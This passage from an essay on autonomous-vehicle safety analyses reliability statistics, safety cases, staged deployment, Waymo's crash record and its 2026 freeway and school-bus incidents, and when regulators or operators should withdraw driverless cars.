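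The last row assumes that testers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a smaller improvement would take far more miles, 215 billion if the cars were only 5% safer. A regulator could require fewer miles if it accepted cars slightly worse than human drivers. But these distances are mostly optimistic, because they treat the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 in the two decades before 2013.

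Aviation engineers faced the same problem long before. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a flight control system that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. At that rate, testing a single copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

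In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London showed that a clean record by itself proves little about future reliability. If users know only that a system has run for *t* hours without failing, its chance of running another *s* hours without failing is roughly t / (t + s). It therefore has an even chance of running another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 10,000 is about one in eleven. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

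### What a software update does to the evidence

These calculations assume that the machine stays the same throughout the test. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and receives a major update every six weeks. Each version then covers about 23 million miles, a twelfth of the distance that Kalra and Paddock's simplest test requires. The earlier miles keep some value after an update, since most of the software stays as it was. But somebody still has to explain, on grounds other than mileage, why a particular change could not have introduced a new danger.

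Developers could instead fit a curve to the fall in a program's failure rate after each repair, and use it to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program. Its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.08% between the first and the sixth repair. But according to the curve, the program would reach the aviation target only after 23 repairs, and the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

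Moving a robot to a new place has a similar effect. Miles driven on wide, dry streets are little evidence of how safely a car will drive on narrow, icy ones. If the hospital moves its carrier from the laundry to a ward, it can't use the record of harmless bumps in the laundry to show that the carrier is safe on the ward.

### Evidence other than miles

The most obvious reply is to count something more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, in a message to a mailing list of safety engineers titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*. Seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal when the car has no driver, and about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), replying under the same title, added that the cars must encounter the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and equally often.

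Crashes are a good proxy for deaths only if a similar share of driverless and human crashes is fatal. American drivers had about 174 reported crashes for each death in 2013. A driverless car that crashed a tenth as often, but whose crashes were ten times as likely to kill, would have the same death rate as a human driver. This could plausibly happen if software avoided nearly every minor scrape in a car park but, when driving at 40 mph, failed to recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, as Uber's did in Tempe. Counting injuries by severity and type of victim makes such a pattern easier to notice.

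Simulation lets engineers repeat a rare emergency thousands of times without endangering anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known dangers, although Waymo ran the study itself. But a set of crashes caused by people cannot include the kinds that only software would cause, and simulated pedestrians behave as they were programmed to, which may differ from how real pedestrians behave.

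Researchers at City have also questioned Kalra and Paddock's starting point. The RAND calculation is based only on a car's mileage. One of the researchers argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, which already justify some confidence in it, and that the better question is how much driving adds to that confidence. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, combines what developers can justify beforehand with the least favourable assumptions about everything else.

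For example, suppose the developers can justify 90% confidence that their car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The least favourable assumption is that the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above the human rate, where a test is least likely to expose the problem. After *n* miles without a death,

odds that the car is safer than human drivers = odds beforehand × e^(0.9rn)

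where *r* is now the human death rate. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes 76 million miles. If the developers could justify only 50% confidence beforehand, they would need 300 million miles, and with 10% they would need 524 million. The method therefore shortens the test a great deal for developers who already have good reasons for confidence, but it moves the argument to what those reasons are. The City researchers have also looked at how to allow for a change in the car or its use, and they found that strong claims remain hard to prove.

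### Safety cases

A safety case gathers in one place the reasons for believing a robot is safe. It begins with a main claim, for example that a carrier robot is acceptably safe in three named corridors outside visiting hours. The developer divides this into smaller claims, such as that the robot detects walking frames, that it stops within a metre on a wet floor, and that porters know how to switch it off. Each needs its own evidence, and the developer has to explain why the smaller claims together justify the main one. Someone who knows the building may then notice that the case doesn't cover days when the lift breaks down and everyone uses the corridor.

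The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. Developers must address a long list of hazards and pitfalls, or justify not addressing them, and have the result independently assessed, but the standard sets no pass mark for performance. The University of York's method for autonomous systems in complex environments starts with the operating context and works through hazards, requirements and design. It also requires a separate argument about what the system does when it leaves that context, as when the hospital robot goes through a propped-open door.

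A safety case is more useful than mileage when something changes, because its structure shows which claims depend on the changed part. If the hospital replaces the flooring, somebody must repeat the braking test but not the test for detecting walking frames.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that its writers had assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long record of service was safe anyway. A developer whose vehicles have driven millions of miles without incident could easily make the same mistake, so the independent assessor matters more than the format of the safety case.

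In the United States, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill that Representative Bob Latta introduced in February, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for their automated vehicles. According to FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026), the January draft would have required the safety case to describe the vehicle's hardware and software, its operational design domain, how it drives normally and avoids crashes, and how it deals with pedestrians and cyclists. But Land Line's *Don’t take the driverless trucking company’s word for it, OOIDA says* (2026) reports that an association of independent truck drivers complains that the government would not have to verify these cases. Companies might not have to submit them before deployment. Consumer Reports also objects that manufacturers could certify their own claims. Britain's 2024 Act is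 stricter, since a minister must assess a car before anyone may use it as self-driving.

A House Energy and Commerce Committee panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* gives September 2027 as the bill's deadline for federal safety standards, but no date for a full House vote. The bill had only two co-sponsors in March. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* quotes a lawyer who thought it might end up in a larger highway bill. The Trump administration was working on its own requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

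### Releasing a robot in stages

If developers cannot remove all uncertainty about safety before deployment, they can still limit how many people it affects. In a staged release, an operator starts with a few machines in an easy setting and expands only if the results are good enough. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies like this, along with rules that regulators plan from the start to revise as evidence arrives.

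An operator can use the formula for failure-free driving to help decide how fast to expand. After *n* miles without a serious injury, it can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/*n* per mile. If the rate is that high, the operator should expect three serious injuries over the next *n* miles, or 30 over the next 10*n*. Doubling total mileage at each stage therefore risks far fewer injuries than multiplying it by eleven, though either way the operator accepts that some people may be hurt.

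To learn more from each stage, the operator should decide beforehand what result would stop the expansion, because after months of investment almost any result can look acceptable. It should also avoid enlarging the fleet and entering a harder setting at the same time, because if injuries then rose, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible. Even a careful sequence will miss dangers that appear only in large fleets, such as the rush of requests to Waymo's remote assistants during San Francisco's power cut.

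### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has followed roughly this course. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in those four areas and Atlanta with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with police-recorded crashes involving human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

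Waymo shows its 95% confidence intervals as bars on a chart. The intervals below come instead from a standard Poisson calculation, which uses Waymo's approximate crash counts and treats the human crash rate as exactly known.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
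| Airbag opening in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

Waymo compiled these figures itself, which is a reason for caution, but it publishes the underlying data, and its employees have described the methods in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which is open to dispute. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The figure for serious injuries is less robust, because Waymo counts these from police reports and leaves a crash out of the category if it can't obtain the report in time. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%.

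The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of crashes that companies had reported to the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Collision Repair Mag reports 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles, compared with 900,509 in about 222 billion miles of human driving. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and the same Poisson calculation gives an interval of about 60% to 76% for that reduction.

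This supports Waymo's general claim, but the results for particular cities differ. In San Francisco, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate only 35% below that of human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies cover different years and count different things, and Waymo's weighting towards busier districts probably raises its human benchmark. Anyone who quotes a single percentage for San Francisco should therefore say what it measures. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 4% higher than for human drivers, but from only about 555,000 miles, far too few to show a real difference.

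Small samples can also make Waymo look safer than it is. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious injuries in the Atlanta area, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Average human drivers would have had about two serious-injury crashes over that distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by chance.

A fair comparison also depends on which human drivers it includes. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, as Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Jacobs adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with an ageing national fleet mainly shows that automatic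 braking works. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that partly addresses this criticism. The study found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers, though it was still under peer review.

An average can also hide a dangerous context. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers cause four injuries per million miles everywhere. A driverless fleet covers 99 million miles of ordinary street, causing 80% fewer injuries than human drivers would, and 1 million miles of roadworks, causing three times as many. In total it causes about 91 injuries, 77% fewer than the 400 human drivers would have caused. The company could truthfully publish that 77% reduction even though its cars were three times as dangerous as human drivers in roadworks. Infobae also reports Koopman's view that dashboards of combined results can serve as public relations and play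 down unusual cases and embarrassing traffic jams.

Waymo's real figures vary in this way too. The company reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer when one vehicle runs into the back of another. Teoh and colleagues partly explain the difference. They found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, while other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind only 40% less often. Because the record leaves out freeways, it provided little evidence about Waymo's driverless freeway trips when California restricted them in November 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as saying that Waymo's cars and software may have changed since many of the miles in its record were driven.

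Waymo does not claim to have shown a reduction in deaths, because it has not driven far enough. Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's simplest test, but that test assumes no deaths, one unchanging system and a benchmark covering every kind of road. Driving that far also took Waymo years of public service, as the sceptical argument predicts. Waymo treats the crash record as a check after deployment, and says it uses its safety case and related tests to decide beforehand whether new software is safe enough.

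Nobody can make the same check on Waymo's competitors, because American companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo has volunteered enough mileage data. The January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would have required companies to report mileage quarterly. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every crash description by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

### The case for deploying early

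Waiting for better evidence means more deaths if the machines are already safer than people. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Kalra and her colleague David Groves, modelled hundreds of possible futures to compare allowing driverless cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands. For example, with about 33,000 road deaths a year, cars that were 10% safer and did all the driving would prevent 3,300 deaths annually. Waiting ten years would therefore mean 33,000 more deaths, although real fleets would take years to grow that large. Waymo cites the RAND study when explaining why it does not wait for perfect technology.

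Nobody could have confirmed the 10% improvement. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that the cars have a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, or more than 250 years for a fleet driving 200 million miles a year. In practice, the rule would allow deployment once somebody, usually the seller, believed the cars were slightly safer.

A car that is slightly safer than the average driver may also be more dangerous than the driver it replaces. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal American crashes. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles, the death rate for everyone else is about 40% below the average, so a car 10% safer than average would be about one and a half times as deadly as a sober driver. Such a car would save lives if it replaced a drunk driver but lead to more deaths if it replaced a careful taxi driver. The RAND argument is therefore much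 stronger for a system with Waymo's record on surface streets than for one whose developer only claims that it is slightly better than average, and it supports early deployment only in settings where there are results to back it up. Reimer goes further and thinks robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than people before they expand.

### Experiments on the public

Counting lives does not settle who may be put at risk to save them. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, argues that introducing a technology whose risks people can discover only in use is an experiment on society. In 2016 he proposed sixteen conditions for judging whether such an experiment is acceptable. They adapt principles from medical research:

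- **Avoiding harm:** there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. The organisers contain and monitor them, expand deliberately, and are able and willing to stop.
- **Doing good:** people can reasonably expect a social benefit, and it is clear who is responsible for each part of the experiment.
- **Respecting autonomy:** the people at risk know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body has approved it.
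- **Justice:** risks and benefits fall fairly, vulnerable people get extra protection, and the organisers reverse or compensate any harm.

Kalra and Groves's argument mostly concerns the expected benefit. It could justify putting slightly safer cars on every street at once. Van de Poel's conditions would not allow this, because a mistake would hurt many people before anyone learned of it. Under his conditions, though, every month of cautious expansion leaves people exposed to worse drivers. Medical researchers accept a similar harm from delay when they run a trial before doctors prescribe a promising drug to everyone. But they can end a trial early if the benefit becomes overwhelming, and a regulator could speed up a staged release for the same reason.

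Consent is the hardest condition to meet on a public road. A passenger chooses to get into a driverless taxi, even if she knows little about its record, but pedestrians don't choose to be near it and can avoid it only by staying off the street. Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in 2018, never agreed to take part in the company's testing. Still, it would be unreasonable to let any one pedestrian veto driverless cars when nobody can veto human drivers, who are also dangerous.

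As with delivery robots, a public authority's decision can partly replace individual consent, provided that the authority sees the evidence and can refuse. This condition matters for the SELF DRIVE Act, which would override many state restrictions. Congress is as democratic as a state legislature, and one national rule would spare companies a confusing mixture of local ones. But if the federal government took over the decision without reading the safety cases, no representative of the public would have examined the evidence. City officials also know things about their streets that a national standard will omit, including which crossings wheelchair users depend on and where the roadworks are.

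## When reliance should be withdrawn

An operator that expands a service in stages also has to decide what would make it cut the service back. Waymo and its regulators faced this decision several times in 2026, because the company's driverless taxis kept entering freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the incidents that led California to act, and its cars have a good record on ordinary streets. The company and its regulators therefore had to decide whether to withdraw generally safe cars from freeways alone.

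### Waymo's freeway service in 2026

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks, according to the recall report it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). A company safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

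On 18 May, seven Waymo robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo said the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade describes a ride that month in which his car sped up among construction signs, police chased it, and he told his fiancée that they were going to die.

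Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 of its driving systems that could operate on freeways without a driver. The new software recognised roadworks better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be in them. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, began resuming freeway operations on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to 29 July, beginning in Phoenix, so the 25 June date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

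The incursions resumed in the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo cars have eight incidents in closed freeway lanes. |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame. |
| 6 November | A car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tries to pass police cars that are holding back traffic. |
| 9 November | Waymo has three more closed-lane incidents. |
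| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides nationwide. |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall over closed lanes and another over officers directing traffic by hand. |

The total of 11 closed-lane incidents comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a second-hand account of the November filing, so it is less certain than the spring figures. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, takes the dates of the Burlingame and Interstate 280 incidents from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The three cars at Burlingame are presumably among the eight. But the incidents dated 5 and 9 November each involve three cars, so someone may have misdated a single event.

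### School buses after a software fix

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as being in the way and drive on.

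Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September 2025. Its engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations but had not hit anyone. The fault appeared only with the August release, so Waymo might have stopped it sooner by going back to the previous version, if that version had no worse problem.

A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the fix. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations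 since March 2026.

The fix could have reduced the rate of violations even if most of them came after it, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year then passed before NHTSA opened the inquiry. Suppose the cars committed 20 violations in those two months and two a month afterwards. The monthly rate would have fallen by 80%, but the cars would still have committed 24 more violations by the following November. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of violations is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the rate changed.

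The later violations remain unexplained. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a car that stopped behind a bus in January 2026, but drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so this account needs confirmation. If it is right, correcting the car's own reasoning about buses would not have been enough to prevent such violations.

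### Six possible grounds for withdrawal

An operator has reason to withdraw a robot if the argument that it is safe no longer matches the setting. A safety case for freeway driving must include a claim that the car will recognise a closed lane, or that other measures will keep it out. The incidents in April and May contradicted that claim. Waymo then lacked an adequate argument for running driverless cars near roadworks, whether or not anyone had been hurt, and was right to restrict its service until it had a better one.

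A problem that recurs after a remedy is more serious, because it also casts doubt on the process that produced the remedy. Waymo believed that its June software worked. But a company can make recurrence hard to see by treating each incident as a different fault. The cars missed ramp signs in April and drove between cones in May, and in November the company attributed the latest recall to "unusual circumstances", as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. For a road worker, these are all the same hazard, a car arriving at speed where there should be none. Regulators should therefore count recurrences by hazard, even when the software faults differ. How serious the hazard is matters too, since a laundry robot that starts bumping trolleys again can probably stay in service while somebody tries another fix.

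Knowing why a car fails matters mainly for deciding how much of the service to withdraw. If engineers know that it fails only where cones separate two open lanes, they may be able to keep it away from such places. If they don't know the cause, they can't tell where else it might fail, so a larger restriction is safer. Knowing the cause isn't enough to justify continuing the service, though. Waymo traced the school-bus fault to a particular release and a specific error in reasoning, but the violations continued.

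An operator's withholding of information can justify withdrawing its robots everywhere, because a regulator relies on the operator for most of its evidence. California suspended Cruise in 2023 partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. There is no comparable finding against Waymo in the freeway or school-bus cases. The public did learn some things late. California's freeway order of 11 November became public only on the 17th, and a crash on 8 May involving an officer's hand signals became widely known through a recall six months later. Such delays make it harder for passengers to judge the service, but they don't show that Waymo hid anything from its regulators.

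People also need a way to stop a robot that is going wrong, and someone to call about it. On Interstate 280, Freedom Bunker reports, several officers blocked the Waymo with their patrol cars, and the Highway Patrol had no communication with the company about the incident. California's new rules require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and let officials have an area cleared of driverless cars within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. That should help when a car is blocking a fire engine. But a car at 65 mph travels about 870 metres in 30 seconds and 3.5 kilometres in two minutes, so a phone call cannot protect a road crew from a car that has just entered their lane.

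A robot should not work in a setting where a failure could kill someone and nobody can reliably interrupt it. Even an officer standing in the road may not be able to do so. In the 8 May crash, according to AutoSpies, a Waymo stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then hid him, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle.

A safer alternative is a weaker reason to withdraw reliance, because if it were enough by itself, an operator would have to retire every robot as soon as somebody built a slightly better one. But a good alternative makes it harder to justify tolerating a known fault. Instead of letting its cars drive themselves on freeways, Waymo could send them along surface streets or put trained people behind the wheel, and it has done both since November. It could also have kept its cars off school bus routes during the hours when children were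 travelling, which would have inconvenienced few passengers.

These grounds suggest that an operator should withdraw its robots from a setting as soon as its safety argument fails there and the failure could kill someone, without waiting for the failure to recur. If the failure recurs after a fix, someone other than the operator should decide when the robots may return. By this standard, Waymo was right to pause its freeway service in the spring but probably resumed it on too little evidence. It should also have restricted driving near school buses in the autumn of 2025 while it was preparing the fix.

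### Whether withdrawal costs lives

Given Waymo's crash record on ordinary streets, taking its cars off the road may put passengers into more dangerous vehicles. How much this raises their risk depends heavily on how much of the service stops.

Waymo provides about half a million trips a week. Suppose the average trip is 5 miles (an invented figure) and every passenger would otherwise ride with a human driver. By Waymo's own figures, its cars avoid about one crash involving serious injury or death for every 5 million miles they drive. Suspending the entire service for 109 days, a period that comes up again later, would then lead to about eight more of these crashes.

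If only freeway driving stops, most trips continue, and some freeway passengers accept a slower route. If 25,000 passengers a week switch to human drivers for 12-mile trips, they will travel about 4.7 million miles in the same period. At the human crash rate in Waymo's comparison, they would have about one serious crash. The true figure may well be lower, because that rate comes from surface streets and freeways are usually safer per mile.

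The restriction also prevents incursions. At the autumn rate of 11 in 40 days, about 30 would have occurred in 109 days. On these assumptions, the restriction prevents as much serious harm as it causes if roughly one incursion in 30 would seriously hurt someone. Nobody knows the real proportion. Eleven incursions without an injury are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an injury risk as high as 24% per incursion. The objection is therefore strong against a complete suspension but inconclusive against a freeway restriction.

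Who bears the risk also matters. Like a pedestrian, a road worker never chose to be near a driverless car, and he cannot leave the site whenever one might come past. An operator therefore needs a stronger justification for exposing him to a fault it knows about than for exposing its passengers.

Waymo's overall record leaves out freeways, so it cannot settle whether the cars should drive on them. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, which supports continuing to allow the cars on city streets. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco quoted by WFTV, thinks the cars remain safer than human drivers but often "can't understand context". Koopman, the safety engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, welcomed California's firmness but said that losing freeways seriously damages Waymo's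 airport business. That loss gives the company a good reason to fix the problem, but also an incentive to conclude too soon that it has.

Restrictions can be narrower than a ban on an entire class of road. After its cars entered flooded streets, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. Every affected car had received these changes by 20 April. Yet in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A narrow restriction protects people only if the operator can reliably detect the conditions the cars are meant to avoid.

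### Who can order a withdrawal

Waymo stopped its freeway rides outside California voluntarily. Whether a public authority could have forced it to depends on the place:

| Place | Who can act | Main test | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The DMV | Whether driverless operation is an "imminent hazard to public safety" | Restrict particular operations, or suspend the permit |
| United States (federal) | The manufacturer or NHTSA | Whether a defect is related to motor vehicle safety | Start a recall, which requires notice and a remedy |
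| Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | The transport secretary | Mainly whether the car still passes the self-driving test and the company meets its obligations | Vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
| European Union | National vehicle authorities | Whether the vehicle presents a serious risk to health or safety, or breaks the rules | Require corrections, restrict use of the vehicle type, or order a recall |

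California's power best suits a fault that occurs in one setting. Rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of a driverless service, so it could close the freeways to Waymo without taking the company's cars off city streets. It acted six days after the incursion at Burlingame. The restriction lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem, which puts the burden of proof on the company. But "imminent hazard" has no numerical definition, so a company cannot tell in advance how many incursions would trigger an order.

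Restriction can also follow approval quickly. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, dated 14 August 2026, approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan in connection with a larger service area and a new vehicle that the DMV had already approved. Within three months, the DMV had closed the freeways to Waymo. The expansion makes the autumn incidents harder to interpret, because a larger service may simply have met more roadworks.

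Federal law, by contrast, requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA if it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect affects safety, according to the provision quoted in NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. NHTSA can also order a recall, but it must first establish that there is a safety defect. A recall does not have to take any cars off the road. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles that could fail to detect chains and gates months after it had updated all of them, and its cars stayed in service throughout the school-bus recall. The June freeway recall did coincide with a withdrawal, but only because Waymo itself had already restricted freeway driving.

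This makes it hard for NHTSA to act quickly when the cause of a fault is uncertain. It began examining the school-bus violations in October 2025 and was still asking 13 months later whether the remedy was adequate, while the cars continued to encounter school buses. A slower process does protect companies from orders based on a misleading video or a few incidents, and NHTSA's decisions affect the whole country. But it would be better if the agency could impose a temporary restriction while it investigated, such as keeping the cars off bus routes at certain hours.

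Because British authorisations will specify locations, the transport secretary should be able to remove motorways from an authorisation while keeping town streets. Her test, whether the car drives safely and legally, is also easier to apply to repeated near misses than a test for defects, because a car that keeps entering closed lanes fails it whatever the cause. European vehicle-approval law concentrates on the vehicle and its type. Whether a city can keep a driverless service off particular roads depends more on national traffic law.

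Under the EU's AI Act, deployers of a high-risk system must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. None of these vehicle rules states such a duty so directly. The deployer is whoever put the system to work, and is often the first to see it fail. The duty does not yet apply, and it will not cover most cars.

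### Evidence for going back

After a withdrawal, the operator has to show that the robot can return. Suppose California wanted to see a tenfold reduction in closed-lane incidents. Waymo's cars had 11 in 40 days, or 0.275 a day, so the target is 0.0275 a day. The formula for failure-free driving that engineers use for test mileage also works for days:

3 / 0.0275 ≈ 109 days

If the cars drove as much as before and had no incidents for 109 days, the DMV could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at least tenfold. This treats the autumn rate as exactly known and each incident as independent, and neither assumption is safe. The seven cars that entered roadworks on 18 May suggest that one confusing closure can catch several cars. The result also depends on when the counting starts:

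| How to count the autumn incidents | Days without an incident needed to show a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|
| 11 cars in the 40 days from 1 October | 109 |
| Seven episodes in the same 40 days, if the three cars on 5 November met one closure and the three on 9 November met another | 171 |
| 11 cars in the 138 days from 25 June, when Waymo began to resume freeway operations | 376 |

The longest period is relevant because the summer seems to have gone well. If the first incursion after the software update was on 1 October, Waymo's cars had gone 98 days without one, almost long enough to pass the 109-day test. They then had 11 in 40 days. The cars probably drove much less on freeways early in the summer, so the 98 days are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. They may also have met different kinds of roadworks in the autumn. A regulator should therefore ask how many closures the cars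 have passed, and of what kinds, before counting days without an incursion in their favour.

A fleet that has stopped using freeways passes no freeway closures, so it can't show that it has become better at handling them. Testing with safety drivers solves this problem, and Waymo has continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Test cars can also seek out closures, which ordinary taxis meet only by chance. If the cars previously failed at one closure in 2,000, they would have to pass about 60,000 without a failure to show a tenfold improvement. Twenty test cars that each passed 30 closures a night could do this in 100 nights.

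The specialists have to take over before a car reaches a road crew, so engineers would need to work out from the car's recorded plans whether it would have entered the closed lane. They would also need to avoid counting an early takeover as a success. Testers can become complacent, as Vasquez did in Tempe, so Waymo would need to monitor them closely.

Simulation can help with the incidents Waymo already knows about. The new software should handle recordings of all 24 incidents from the spring and autumn, and thousands of variations on them. That is a minimum requirement, because the June software could presumably handle the closures that had prompted it. A better test would use layouts the engineers had never seen, chosen by someone outside the company. Road crews would be a good choice, since they know how cones fall over and how closures move during the night.

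Ending a trial after a single incursion would be a strict standard. Cars that had cut their incursion rate exactly tenfold would have only a 5% chance of getting through 109 days without one. To have an 80% chance, they would need to have cut the rate by a factor of about 130. That standard may be reasonable when people are working in the road, but the DMV should choose it deliberately and say so before the trial starts. If the DMV will tolerate one incursion, the trial has to last about 172 days to give the same confidence.

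A company can also return under restrictions. The California State Assembly records that the DMV reinstated the permit of Pony.ai, another driverless-car company, in late 2022 but required it to use a safety driver, and later suspended the permit again. Waymo could similarly start with a few routes for which the state publishes every closure, at hours when little work takes place. This caution would slow learning. With a fifth of its previous freeway driving, Waymo would need five times as long to gather the same evidence, and a trial that avoided most roadworks would produce almost no evidence about them.

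CBS News reports that the DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has given no timetable, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Freeway rides were still suspended in late November 2026, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, and Waymo had not completed the remedy for closed lanes.

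## What withdrawal requires in practice

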